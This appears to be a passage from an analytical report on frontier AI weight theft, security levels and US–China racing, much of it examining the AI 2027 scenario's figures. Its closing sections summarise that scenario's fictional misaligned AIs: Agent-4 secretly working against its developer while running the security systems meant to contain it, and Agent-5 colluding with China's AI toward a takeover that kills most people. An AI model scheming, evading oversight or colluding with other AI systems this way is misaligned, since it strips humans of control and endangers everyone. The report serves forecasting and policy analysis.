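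The thread gives no figure for China's compute. If China had a fifth of the leader's compute, as in Levin's example, and its speed-up shrank in proportion, its research would run at twice the pace of unaided humans while the leader's ran at ten times. The leader would pull away quickly while it kept working, but if it paused for six months, China would make twelve months of progress at human pace, instead of the six it would have made without the theft. The pause would therefore use up twice as much of the lead.

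Like Aschenbrenner, the participant wants strong security ready before such a model exists, and he adds that it would improve the United States' negotiating position. He doubts that weak security would in practice force the company to pause while it built its defences, especially if progress is fast. He also thinks such a pause might come at the wrong time, because a leader would do better to pause once it has transformative AI than to use up the time beforehand.

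One of LessWrong's developers disputes that the government could secure the company. He says protecting it against nation states would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and he doesn't expect it to happen, particularly for models that need internet access or that thousands of people can reach. If he is right, Levin's example is too optimistic in assuming only one theft. A thief that stole every model as soon as the leader finished it would have Agent-GPT-9 in month 8, the same time as the leader, and would be behind only in the number of copies it could run.

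### Whether security encourages racing

Better weight security could speed up a race, although the scenarios so far suggest it would slow one down. If a rival can steal the winner's model, the winner won't be the only one with superintelligence for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less of a disaster. Better security makes a victory last, which gives both sides more reason to want to win. The LessWrong developer similarly thinks the leader would be less tempted to sprint if it expected its opponents to catch up almost at once.

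Judging by their record, I don't think the risk of theft deters companies. By Thiergart's and Dean's estimates, the leading laboratories could not have stopped an ordinary state operation to steal their weights in 2024 or early 2025, but they kept building larger models. They expected to earn money from a model whether or not a foreign government had a copy. A government that wants lasting military superiority might be easier to deter, since a quick theft would take away much of the advantage it wanted.

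The argument also leaves out a country's chance of winning, which should matter as well as the size of the prize. On Levin's assumptions, a rival with the stolen weights has about a 9% chance of finishing first. If it must first build its own Agent-GPT-7, its chance drops below 1%. So, roughly, security would give the rival more reason to race only if it made victory at least nine times as valuable to the rival. Security also gives the leader less reason to hurry, because it can slow down and still expect to win. The worry is much more serious when two projects have equally good models and equal numbers of chips, because security then raises the stakes for both while leaving their odds about even.

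Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same premise, that theft makes a lead hard to keep, and use it to argue against racing. A country would race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They doubt that being slightly ahead would provide it. If capability rises through many levels, a country might need to be at capability level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. Competitors who can steal the leader's weights will not fall that far behind. They think a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to bring the laboratories to security level 4 or 5.

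They express the argument as a game between two countries that each choose whether to race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
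| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, racing is better whatever the other country does. In the last, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than refraining. If the other country refrains, racing and refraining are both worth 3. If the other country races, racing is worth 1 and refraining 0. A government with even a slight doubt about its rival would therefore still race. Theft would change the decision only if it made racing alone worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2, for example, a country would do better to refrain as long as it thought its rival less than 50% likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but racing would still never be worse in the last version with any numbers that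 kept their ranking of the outcomes.

However, they don't base their argument on the table. Racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's choice as fixed. They argue that agreements and carefully designed deterrence could also change that choice.

In Levin's example, a thief that steals only once reaches superintelligence 32 months after the leader. If superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing believe, that could be long enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. The stolen Agent-GPT-7 would give the thief some protection in the meantime, perhaps by improving the software that flies its drones, but the thief would still be behind. This suggests that theft rules out domination only if the thief can repeat it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of their considerations conclusive, and they allow that developers might use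 AI to build defences that reliably keep attackers out. They also say the thief must be skilled enough to run and improve what it steals, though they note that AI systems could supply some of that expertise.

### Theft as a way of checking on a rival

The LessWrong developer has another reason to doubt that security calms a race, which he gives more weight than the point about sprinting. Stealing a rival's model shows a country what the rival has, and without that knowledge it may fear the worst. He asks readers to imagine two equally matched countries that each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each invests more to insure against it, sees the other doing the same, and invests more again. Counting each other's nuclear weapons helps states avoid this, and he thinks access to each other's models might do the same. He guesses that the best arrangement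 would let major nations use competing models.

One objection is that a country can count a rival's warheads without gaining any, but a country that inspects a model by stealing it also gets the model. A model that automates research can also help build its successor, whereas a warhead is little help in making the next one. And once a country has several thousand warheads, more of them add almost nothing, so it can stop building them. A country that left its copy of Agent-GPT-7 idle might give its opponent an enormous advantage, and even the belief that it would do so would be enough to make it race. The developer accepts that it is "very scary" for more of the world's resources to go into AI research with the best model, but he still expects compute to matter more than weights. If he is right, models are more like warheads than the objection implies.

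Another participant proposes letting each side test the other's model through a limited interface, without holding the weights. It would be hard to know that the interface leads to the rival's best model and that the rival hasn't deliberately weakened it. The developer agrees that such access would bring much of the same benefit if a country could verify both. The participant who proposed it thinks a good enough system is possible with considerable effort, and that spies may end up doing the job anyway.

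## AI 2027: when the theft happens and why it happens only once

Levin assumed a single theft, and one of his critics doubted that anything would prevent a second. AI 2027 also has a single theft, but it specifies the date and target and explains why no second theft follows. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows two fictional laboratories month by month, the American leader OpenBrain and the leading Chinese company DeepCent. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, when the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research around it.

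### Agent-1 or something better

In early 2026 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-1, makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. If China stole the weights, it could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. OpenBrain's security is at level 2 on RAND's scale, typical of a fast-growing technology company with 3,000 staff. By the middle of the year the weights are on a server with level 3 security, which should stop criminal gangs but not a determined state.

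China's cyber force believes it can steal the weights with help from its spies, "but perhaps only once". OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. So the Chinese leadership has to decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's defences improving faster than China's ability to get past them.

Figures in the scenario's security supplement suggest that waiting was clearly better, though the scenario presents this as a hard choice. Dean puts DeepCent's own research multiplier at 1.15 in December 2025 and 1.5 a year later. By the end of 2026, China's own models would therefore speed up its research as much as an Agent-1 stolen in July. Until then, the stolen copy would add at most half a month of progress per month, or about two and a half months in total.

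Agent-2, the next model, triples OpenBrain's pace. DeepCent would have had a multiplier of 1.5 anyway, so stealing Agent-2 adds a month and a half of progress every month. In less than two months, that exceeds everything DeepCent could have gained from stealing Agent-1. From February to December 2027, it would add fifteen months. This estimate is too high because DeepCent has fewer chips than OpenBrain and its own models would have kept improving. But even if the true gain were five months, waiting for Agent-2 would still be better than stealing Agent-1, unless waiting more than halved the chance of success.

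The same reasoning favours waiting beyond Agent-2. OpenBrain's multiplier is 4 in March 2027 and 10 by June, and a theft cancels whatever gap has built up by the time it happens. A thief that could get in at any time would therefore wait for the later models. China steals Agent-2 in February because it may not be able to get in later.

### February 2027

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 but doesn't release it. The model is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, though only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running.

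In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. Officials care most about its hacking ability. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can run at once. The President decides against nationalising the company and instead adds security requirements to its defence contract. Chinese spies inside OpenBrain already know about Agent-2, and Beijing orders the theft before the new requirements can make a difference. One of OpenBrain's monitoring systems detects the transfer early in the morning, and the company tells the White House.

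OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the version China steals is very recent but starts to go out of date the next day.

Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it waited too long and hadn't put enough effort into infiltrating the company. It steals algorithmic secrets from American laboratories but can't do much with them because it has no serious AI project of its own. A country that plans to wait for a better model therefore has to start preparing years before it knows which model it will steal.

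The order of events matters more to the argument than the date of February 2027. The theft succeeds because a model that triples the pace of research arrives while OpenBrain is still near security level 3. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI will be able to do all of a top engineer's coding. That delay would give a company more time to secure its weights, but Dean expects companies to invest heavily in security only once their models are valuable enough to justify it. If he is right, slower progress would postpone both the theft and the defences against it.

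### OpenBrain's security by date

In Dean's forecast, fractions mark a company that is partway between two security levels.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the leading model's weights | 2 TB | 4 TB | 8 TB | 10 TB | 8 TB | 5 TB |
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
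| DeepCent's level for weights | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Staff leaking those secrets to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The weights file grows until April 2027 because OpenBrain keeps training larger models. It then shrinks because automated researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer weights.

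Dean allows about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5, even if the government makes it a top priority. OpenBrain passes level 3 in late 2026 and reaches level 5 in December 2027, ten months after the theft. DeepCent's weights are better protected than OpenBrain's for most of 2027 because Beijing fears American sabotage and starts securing them earlier. It has also concentrated much of its computing at one site, while OpenBrain's data centres are spread out.

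To estimate the number of spies, AI 2027 starts by assuming that 0.5% of the people with access are compromised, which Dean says roughly matches the Manhattan Project. That share peaks at 1% in 2026. OpenBrain then cuts the number of people with access from 2,000 to 300 in four months, which it can do because AI has taken over much of the work.

### Two small polls

Dean took some of these estimates from anonymous polls at two AI security workshops. At the first, held in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered. Twenty-one (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, four were neutral, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a whole development effort could reach level 5 in under six months, even with a dedicated government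 budget of more than $100 billion.

The second poll, at an online session in January 2025, asked a panel of ten for probabilities.

| Question | Panel's answer | What Dean assumed |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
| If the government learns that China has stolen a model that is very good at hacking, will it bring security to level 5 within six months? | 32.8% | Level 5 takes about 12 months |
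| Will the Stargate cluster, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or one of similar size reach level 5 before 2028? | 41.5% | OpenBrain reaches it around the end of 2027 |
| Would 200 top researchers in a US government project include at least one spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | One remains until August 2027 |

The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not the probability they gave to a theft. Someone who thought a theft was 55% likely would have agreed, and so would someone who was certain of it. If the 27 had been a random sample of security experts, the share of all such experts who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 89%, still a majority. But people who spend a day at a workshop on AI security probably take the danger more seriously than their colleagues.

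Ten people are too few to settle whether discovery is more likely than not. If 46.9% is an average, one participant changing their answer from 20% to 80% would raise it to 52.9%. Dean raised the estimates for discovery and for level 5 before 2028 because his scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants may have had in mind. That is a fair reason, and the changes are well within the panel's margin of error, but both make a second theft less likely.

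The polls therefore suggest that people who work on the problem think a state will probably steal a leading model this decade. They provide little evidence about whether this would happen as early as February 2027. Neither poll included a question about whether a thief who had succeeded once could do it again, and much of the rest of the scenario depends on this.

### Why nobody steals Agent-3

OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March 2027, a month after the theft, and Agent-4 by September. It has both before its security reaches level 5, so AI 2027 has to explain why China doesn't steal them too.

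In a footnote, AI 2027 explains the lack of a second theft mainly by the size of the file. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, which does little harm to its research. Another theft like the first would then take more than three months. This doesn't guarantee protection against the most capable kind of state operation, which China could mount. But American intelligence agencies have inspected the data centres and put their own spies on alert, and they are confident that they would at least see such an attempt coming.

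After publication, a reader called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially since China could also copy models through their outputs. One of the scenario's authors replied that the theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that leaving it out had been a toss-up. He remembered two main reasons for leaving it out. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and China had too little to gain because it was only two or three months behind throughout 2027.

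The second reason is more convincing when combined with the limit on outgoing data. On its own it looks weak, because OpenBrain's multiplier in August is 25, so two months of its work amount to about fifty months of research at human pace, which a rival should want very much. But if a copy takes three months to leave the building and DeepCent is two months behind, DeepCent will have built something as good by the time China has the whole file. The limit only needs to make theft slower than the rival's own research.

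This protection weakens as the models shrink. Under the same limit, a transfer that takes three months for April's 10-terabyte model would take about two and a half months for August's 8-terabyte model and one and a half for December's 5-terabyte model. One and a half months is shorter than DeepCent's lag, so the limit alone would no longer be enough. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain reaches level 5 just in time. If the security work ran a few months late, as large security projects often do, China would have another chance to steal the weights.

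It is also unclear how much of this measure is new in 2027. Dean describes restricting fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge in reaching level 3, and expects companies to do it in 2026. OpenBrain is past level 3 when it loses Agent-2. The restrictions after the theft must therefore be much tighter than the earlier ones, which makes it harder to accept the claim that they have little downside.

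#### The case for a second theft

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication thought China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models and partly because it seemed possible to compress a model further than he had thought. Research published in 2026 concluded that, because of compression, a file's full size protects it less reliably than it appears to.

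He was more confident that China would get the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. A rival with a decent model of its own could distill what the second stage added, without needing the whole file. How much this would help the rival depends on which stage produces most of the ability. AI 2027 seems to assume very large models that get much of their ability from the first stage, and the reviewer wasn't sure whether that would hold. He thought Dean's forecast had overlooked this kind of copying, but that including it would make only a moderate difference.

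The reviewer still considered a single theft plausible, so he and the author disagreed only slightly. He pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good, so a second theft would mean losing two of the three. A fast takeoff also leaves time for only a few attempts, because each takes months.

Some events in the scenario strengthen his case. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much to run and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Anyone with an account can then distill it. Its weights are presumably a smaller file too, and the US government believes that terrorists who obtained them might be able to destroy civilisation.

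For the theft to happen only once, OpenBrain also has to discover it quickly, and in the story it does so the same morning. Dean's panel gave slightly less than even odds that the government would know within a month, and Agent-3 arrives a month after the theft. A thief that nobody had noticed would face the old defences and could take the new model as well. If an unnoticed thief would usually come back and succeed, a single theft can't be much more likely than prompt discovery. That puts the chance of a single theft at around 50%, close to the author's description of a toss-up.

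In August, the more cautious of China's leaders suggest another, more determined attempt to steal the weights. By then a remaining spy has told them what Agent-3 can do, how it is designed and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. Wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees expose the spy the same month. So China steals weights only once in the scenario, but it keeps its access to OpenBrain's secrets for another six months.

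In AI 2027, OpenBrain's efforts to prevent a second theft also weaken its control over its own AI. By September, Agent-4 runs much of the company's cybersecurity, because it is better at hacking than any human and OpenBrain fears infiltration. But Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain, and it now controls some of the systems meant to contain it.

A second theft would matter most a month later, when a committee of company and government representatives considers whether to stop using Agent-4. Opponents of a pause argue that DeepCent is just two months behind. If DeepCent also had Agent-4, that lead would be gone, and the committee would also have to worry about what an untrustworthy model was doing in China.

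### No confirmed theft so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. As with leaked secrets, this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

The copying that officials have publicly described used the models' outputs. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say DeepSeek used the material to train V3 and R1, though Brundage had seen no conclusive evidence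 of this in early 2025. China can query released models as a customer, so it has another reason to save its one chance at weight theft for an unreleased model like Agent-2.

The same month, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) explains that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of copying its best model, but a state agency has far more people and money than a small firm, and it wouldn't report the weaknesses it found.

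In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments. It says RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

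Anthropic's own statements don't suggest a much higher security level, though. Faisal reports that the company said in an August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no leading developer could stop them.

Dean forecast 3.3 for OpenBrain's weights in December 2026. If the assessments are right, his figure was slightly too high, but it was a good forecast for one made twenty months earlier. In that case, the real companies are also about as exposed as OpenBrain is two months before it loses Agent-2.

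OpenAI and Anthropic may already have something worth stealing besides a research speed-up. According to US officials cited by Mehta, both have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. A rival that wanted only that software wouldn't need the weights, and the software would probably be a much smaller file.

Constantin reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies (*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In AI 2027, by contrast, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team only after the theft. A few experienced recruits are still much less than the national effort that Dean thinks level 5 requires. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. She says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside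 networks and restricting what employees can access, which could slow the development of new models.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the laboratories could do much more and should be required to. In 2024, 17 of the 27 workshop participants held a similar view. If a top-priority government programme began now, the companies would reach level 5 around the end of 2027, based on Dean's estimate of 12 months.

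## AI 2027: why the thief falls behind again

After the theft of February 2027, DeepCent has Agent-2 but can't run it well. In AI 2027, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's processing power. Its chips are a mix of smuggled, older and Chinese-made ones that are hard to link together, and its training code is slower and fails more often. Fixing these problems takes effort and testing more than new ideas, so DeepCent uses the stolen model to help. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does.

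China doesn't get another model, because OpenBrain has restricted the data that can leave its buildings. DeepCent has to keep up through its own research, and by August it is falling behind.

### Near parity, then divergence

Dean forecasts a progress multiplier for each laboratory. The last row of this table divides DeepCent's by OpenBrain's.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
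| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ratio barely moved between December 2026 and April 2027, even though DeepCent stole the model in that period, because OpenBrain's multiplier more than doubled over the same four months. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its multiplier in April would have been roughly what OpenBrain's was in October 2026, a little under 2, and the ratio would have dropped below 0.4. The stolen model therefore doubled DeepCent's pace, which was just enough to keep the ratio level.

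The ratio for December 2026 also overstates DeepCent's position. A laboratory with no AI help has a multiplier of 1, so when multipliers are low, even a laboratory with a poor model is fairly close to the leader. If we count only the speed that AI adds, DeepCent gets half of OpenBrain's benefit before the theft, three-quarters in April and three-eighths by August.

OpenBrain widens its lead because it builds a better model almost immediately. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help it make two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in long strings of numbers that carry far more information than written words. The other is a way to train a model to quickly reach answers that previously took long, compute-heavy reasoning. The resulting model, Agent-3, codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

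DeepCent also speeds up. Agent-2 had tripled OpenBrain's pace in January, and by August DeepCent has a multiplier of 10, after training the stolen weights further and with some help from leaked secrets. But AI 2027 still puts DeepCent at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. Dean's figures imply 40%. The real difference could be larger, because a multiplier compares a laboratory with its own speed without AI, and DeepCent's researchers might have been slower than OpenBrain's to begin with.

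### Fewer months behind, but further behind

The calendar lead over DeepCent falls from six months before the theft to two months in August, so by that measure the theft works very well. The capability lead, which is the amount of progress separating the two models, grows instead. AI 2027 doesn't state the capability lead, so the capability figures below are this report's own estimates, as is the calendar lead for April.

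| | Just before the theft | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Oct 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead | 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |
| Capability lead, in months of progress at human pace | 12 | 4 to 5 | 33 | 95 |

Each estimate of the lead is the progress OpenBrain has made since it was where DeepCent is now, measured in months at human pace. In the six months before the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier averages about 2, which gives a lead of 6 × 2 = 12 months. AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. If it grows at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it averages a little over 16, and two months at that pace give a lead of about 33 months. The lead would be 20 months if the multiplier were 10 for both months and 50 if it were 25, so it is larger than the original 12 in every case.

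We can check the August figure of 33 months by comparing the two laboratories' progress since April. By Dean's multipliers, OpenBrain makes about 50 months of progress by August and DeepCent about 26. OpenBrain therefore adds 24 months to its existing lead of four or five, for a capability lead of about 28 months. That is close enough to 33, given how rough the inputs are.

The two leads move in opposite directions because OpenBrain's research is now so much faster. By October, when Agent-4 speeds up research 70 times, a two-month lead equals almost eight years of progress at human pace.

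The theft still leaves DeepCent better off. If it had remained six months behind, OpenBrain's capability lead in August would have been about 57 months. DeepCent can also advance quickly once it has a fast model of its own. At its August pace, it would need a little over three months to reach the level OpenBrain had reached that month, and less than two if it speeds up as Dean forecasts.

These months of progress vary in value. The multipliers cover only better algorithms, which account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from more compute and doesn't speed up, so AI 2027 estimates that a tenfold multiplier makes total progress only about five times as fast. Discoveries also get harder to find. If human researchers would exhaust an approach in five to ten years, a laboratory working at 100 times their pace would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. A leader that has exhausted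 an approach has to wait for a new idea, and the thief can close much of the gap in the meantime.

Which lead matters depends on what the leader wants to do with it. The calendar lead limits how long the leader can pause, while the capability lead has more to do with what its model could do to the other side, which frightens both governments in August. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyberwar. In capability, the theft gave China a few months of near equality, followed by a wider gap than before.

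### Twice the chips

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds that America's advantage is compute. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, and projects little change through 2027. The best chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on equipment from America and its allies. Export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%, and in 2025 those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones.

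The United States has five times China's compute, but its lead is much shorter than that ratio might suggest because American compute is divided among companies. Google, which probably had the most chips, had about 15% of the world's supply, OpenAI had 5–10%, and China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies and puts 10% of the world's compute into one project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. The leader therefore has only one and a half to two times as much compute as the thief.

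The scenario's assumption that China merges its AI projects is generous to China, and so far it has turned out wrong. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the scenario's own forecasters, says they would probably have heard by then if the Chinese government had merged the projects. Without a merger before the theft, the stolen model would go to a single company with far fewer chips, which would fall behind sooner.

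The AI Futures Project describes AI 2027 as putting China three to six months behind through 2028, which differs slightly from the scenario itself, where China is two months behind from August to October 2027.

A leader with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments, which matters because research has to wait for experimental results. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) separate choosing and interpreting experiments from coding and running them. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole then goes only about five times as fast, because people still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. If AI also takes over those decisions, at the level of the best human researchers, research goes 25 times as fast.

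*Why America Wins* uses the same figure to dismiss the idea that China could win on talent. It argues that if 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times as fast, then two to four times as many people should hardly matter. This doesn't quite follow, because if the pace rises smoothly with talent, the same figure implies that four times as many people would make progress nearly twice as fast, an advantage as large as the leader's in chips. The better reason to discount human talent is that both sides will soon have far more AI researchers than human ones, though the thief will have them only because it stole a model or built one as good.

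The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the compute serves customers.

### If researchers could replace experiments

The stolen model gives the thief more researchers but no extra experiments, so its value depends on how well researchers can substitute for experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. A thief with half as many chips could run as many copies of the same model with 12% of its compute. To match OpenBrain's experiments, it would have to use 50% of its compute and take most of the extra chips away from training.

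Forethought's formula for the pace of research shows how much this matters. Its parameter ρ represents how well labour can make up for scarce compute. Suppose the leader has 1 unit of compute and the thief has ½, and each gets 1,000 times the labour of its own human staff from a model. The results are this report's own calculations, and a pace of 1 is that of the leader's staff without the model.

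| How well labour replaces experiments | ρ | Leader's pace | Thief's pace with the model | Thief's pace without it | Thief's share of the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Somewhat | −0.2 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 57% |
| Well enough to give the 25-fold figure | −0.04 | 25 | 17 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Perfectly | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 | Almost 100% |

In the top row, the theft speeds up the thief's research by only 50%. In the bottom row, it makes the research more than 600 times as fast and cancels the leader's advantage in chips. So the claim that the thief falls behind depends on the shortage of experiments. If clever enough researchers could do without experiments, the stolen weights would be almost as useful to a country with half the chips as to the leader.

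The third row is the closest to the AI Futures Project's own view, and in it the theft is worth a great deal. It also suggests that chips explain only part of DeepCent's position in August. With an equally good model, a laboratory with half the compute would run at two-thirds of OpenBrain's pace, but Dean puts DeepCent at two-fifths. The rest of the shortfall comes from having an older model. OpenBrain had Agent-3 a month after the theft, too soon for DeepCent's shortage of chips to have made much difference. DeepCent first fell behind because of research OpenBrain was already doing when the weights were stolen.

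The calculation depends on the 25-fold figure, and the evidence for that figure is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland base it mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical cases, and they say their forecast relies substantially on intuition. People who expect a slower takeoff think a shortage of chips would limit progress more. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, describes their objection: better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, but finding those algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. If the sceptics are right, both the leader's lead and the thief's gain from the theft would grow more slowly.

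Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to rise past 25, reaching 250 with an AI that is vastly better than the best human researchers. An AI that is better than any human at choosing experiments can speed up a laboratory's progress because the laboratory learns more from each one. A thief who steals the weights also gets this judgement, so stealing a later model would help more with the shortage of experiments than stealing Agent-2 did.

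### Spies and sabotage

After the theft, the US President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China already has 40% of its AI compute in one heavily guarded zone and has cut the site's external connections.

China gets more help from its remaining spy. Until August, the spy passes on secrets that help DeepCent get more out of the stolen weights than OpenBrain did in January. After that, DeepCent can no longer follow OpenBrain's research, just as Agent-4 is on the way.

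Sabotage becomes important only late in the year. Dean estimates that American attacks lower DeepCent's multiplier by 3% in April, 10% in August and 40% in December. Chinese attacks lower OpenBrain's by 2%, 3% and 5% on the same dates. (One of his footnotes has China holding OpenBrain's August multiplier down from 27.78 to 25. That would be a slowdown of 10%, which contradicts his table.)

Without the sabotage, DeepCent's December multiplier would be about 333 instead of 200, and OpenBrain's would be about 1,050 instead of 1,000. The ratio of DeepCent's multiplier to OpenBrain's would then be 0.32 instead of 0.2. DeepCent would still have lost ground since August, when the ratio was 0.4, but more slowly.

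Dean took part of this estimate from his poll of ten security specialists. They thought that for sabotage to gain the United States an extra month of lead within three months, US AI would need to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's could. OpenBrain's advantage is fourfold in August and fiftyfold in December. Sabotage works well only with a large lead in hacking, so a leader that has lost its lead to a theft can't count on sabotage to restore it.

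### Two months as a reason not to stop

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to shelve the model and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They fear that a pause would give China the lead and, with it, control over the future. In October the committee considering whether to stop using Agent-4 hears the same argument, that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a last-minute treaty.

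DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain because it stole OpenBrain's model weights. In July the other American companies release models that approach the one OpenBrain had in January, so they are roughly six months behind, at least in their public models. Without the theft, DeepCent would have been about as far behind, and OpenBrain would have had no close rival in the autumn of 2027.

AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

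In the race ending, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and carries on. By November DeepCent is three months behind, a gap equal to more than 20 years of progress at human pace. China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" They see no need for a pause now that the lead is growing, though a month earlier it had been too short for one. It is hard to think of a lead that would have persuaded them to stop, so better weight security might not have changed their decision.

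OpenBrain wins the race, but humans lose control of its AI. Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China's best AI is also misaligned, and it secretly makes a deal with Agent-5. The two AIs persuade both governments to replace them with a single jointly designed system, which kills almost everyone in 2030. The theft affects this ending mainly by helping to keep a Chinese competitor in the race. American officials fear that competitor, so they give Agent-5 more freedom and later let it into the armed forces.

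In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain doesn't get back to Agent-4's October level until January 2028, with Safer-2. The switch delays OpenBrain by about three months, one month more than its lead over DeepCent, and in December the two companies have models of similar ability. If DeepCent had still been six months behind, OpenBrain could have made the same switch and kept about half of its lead.

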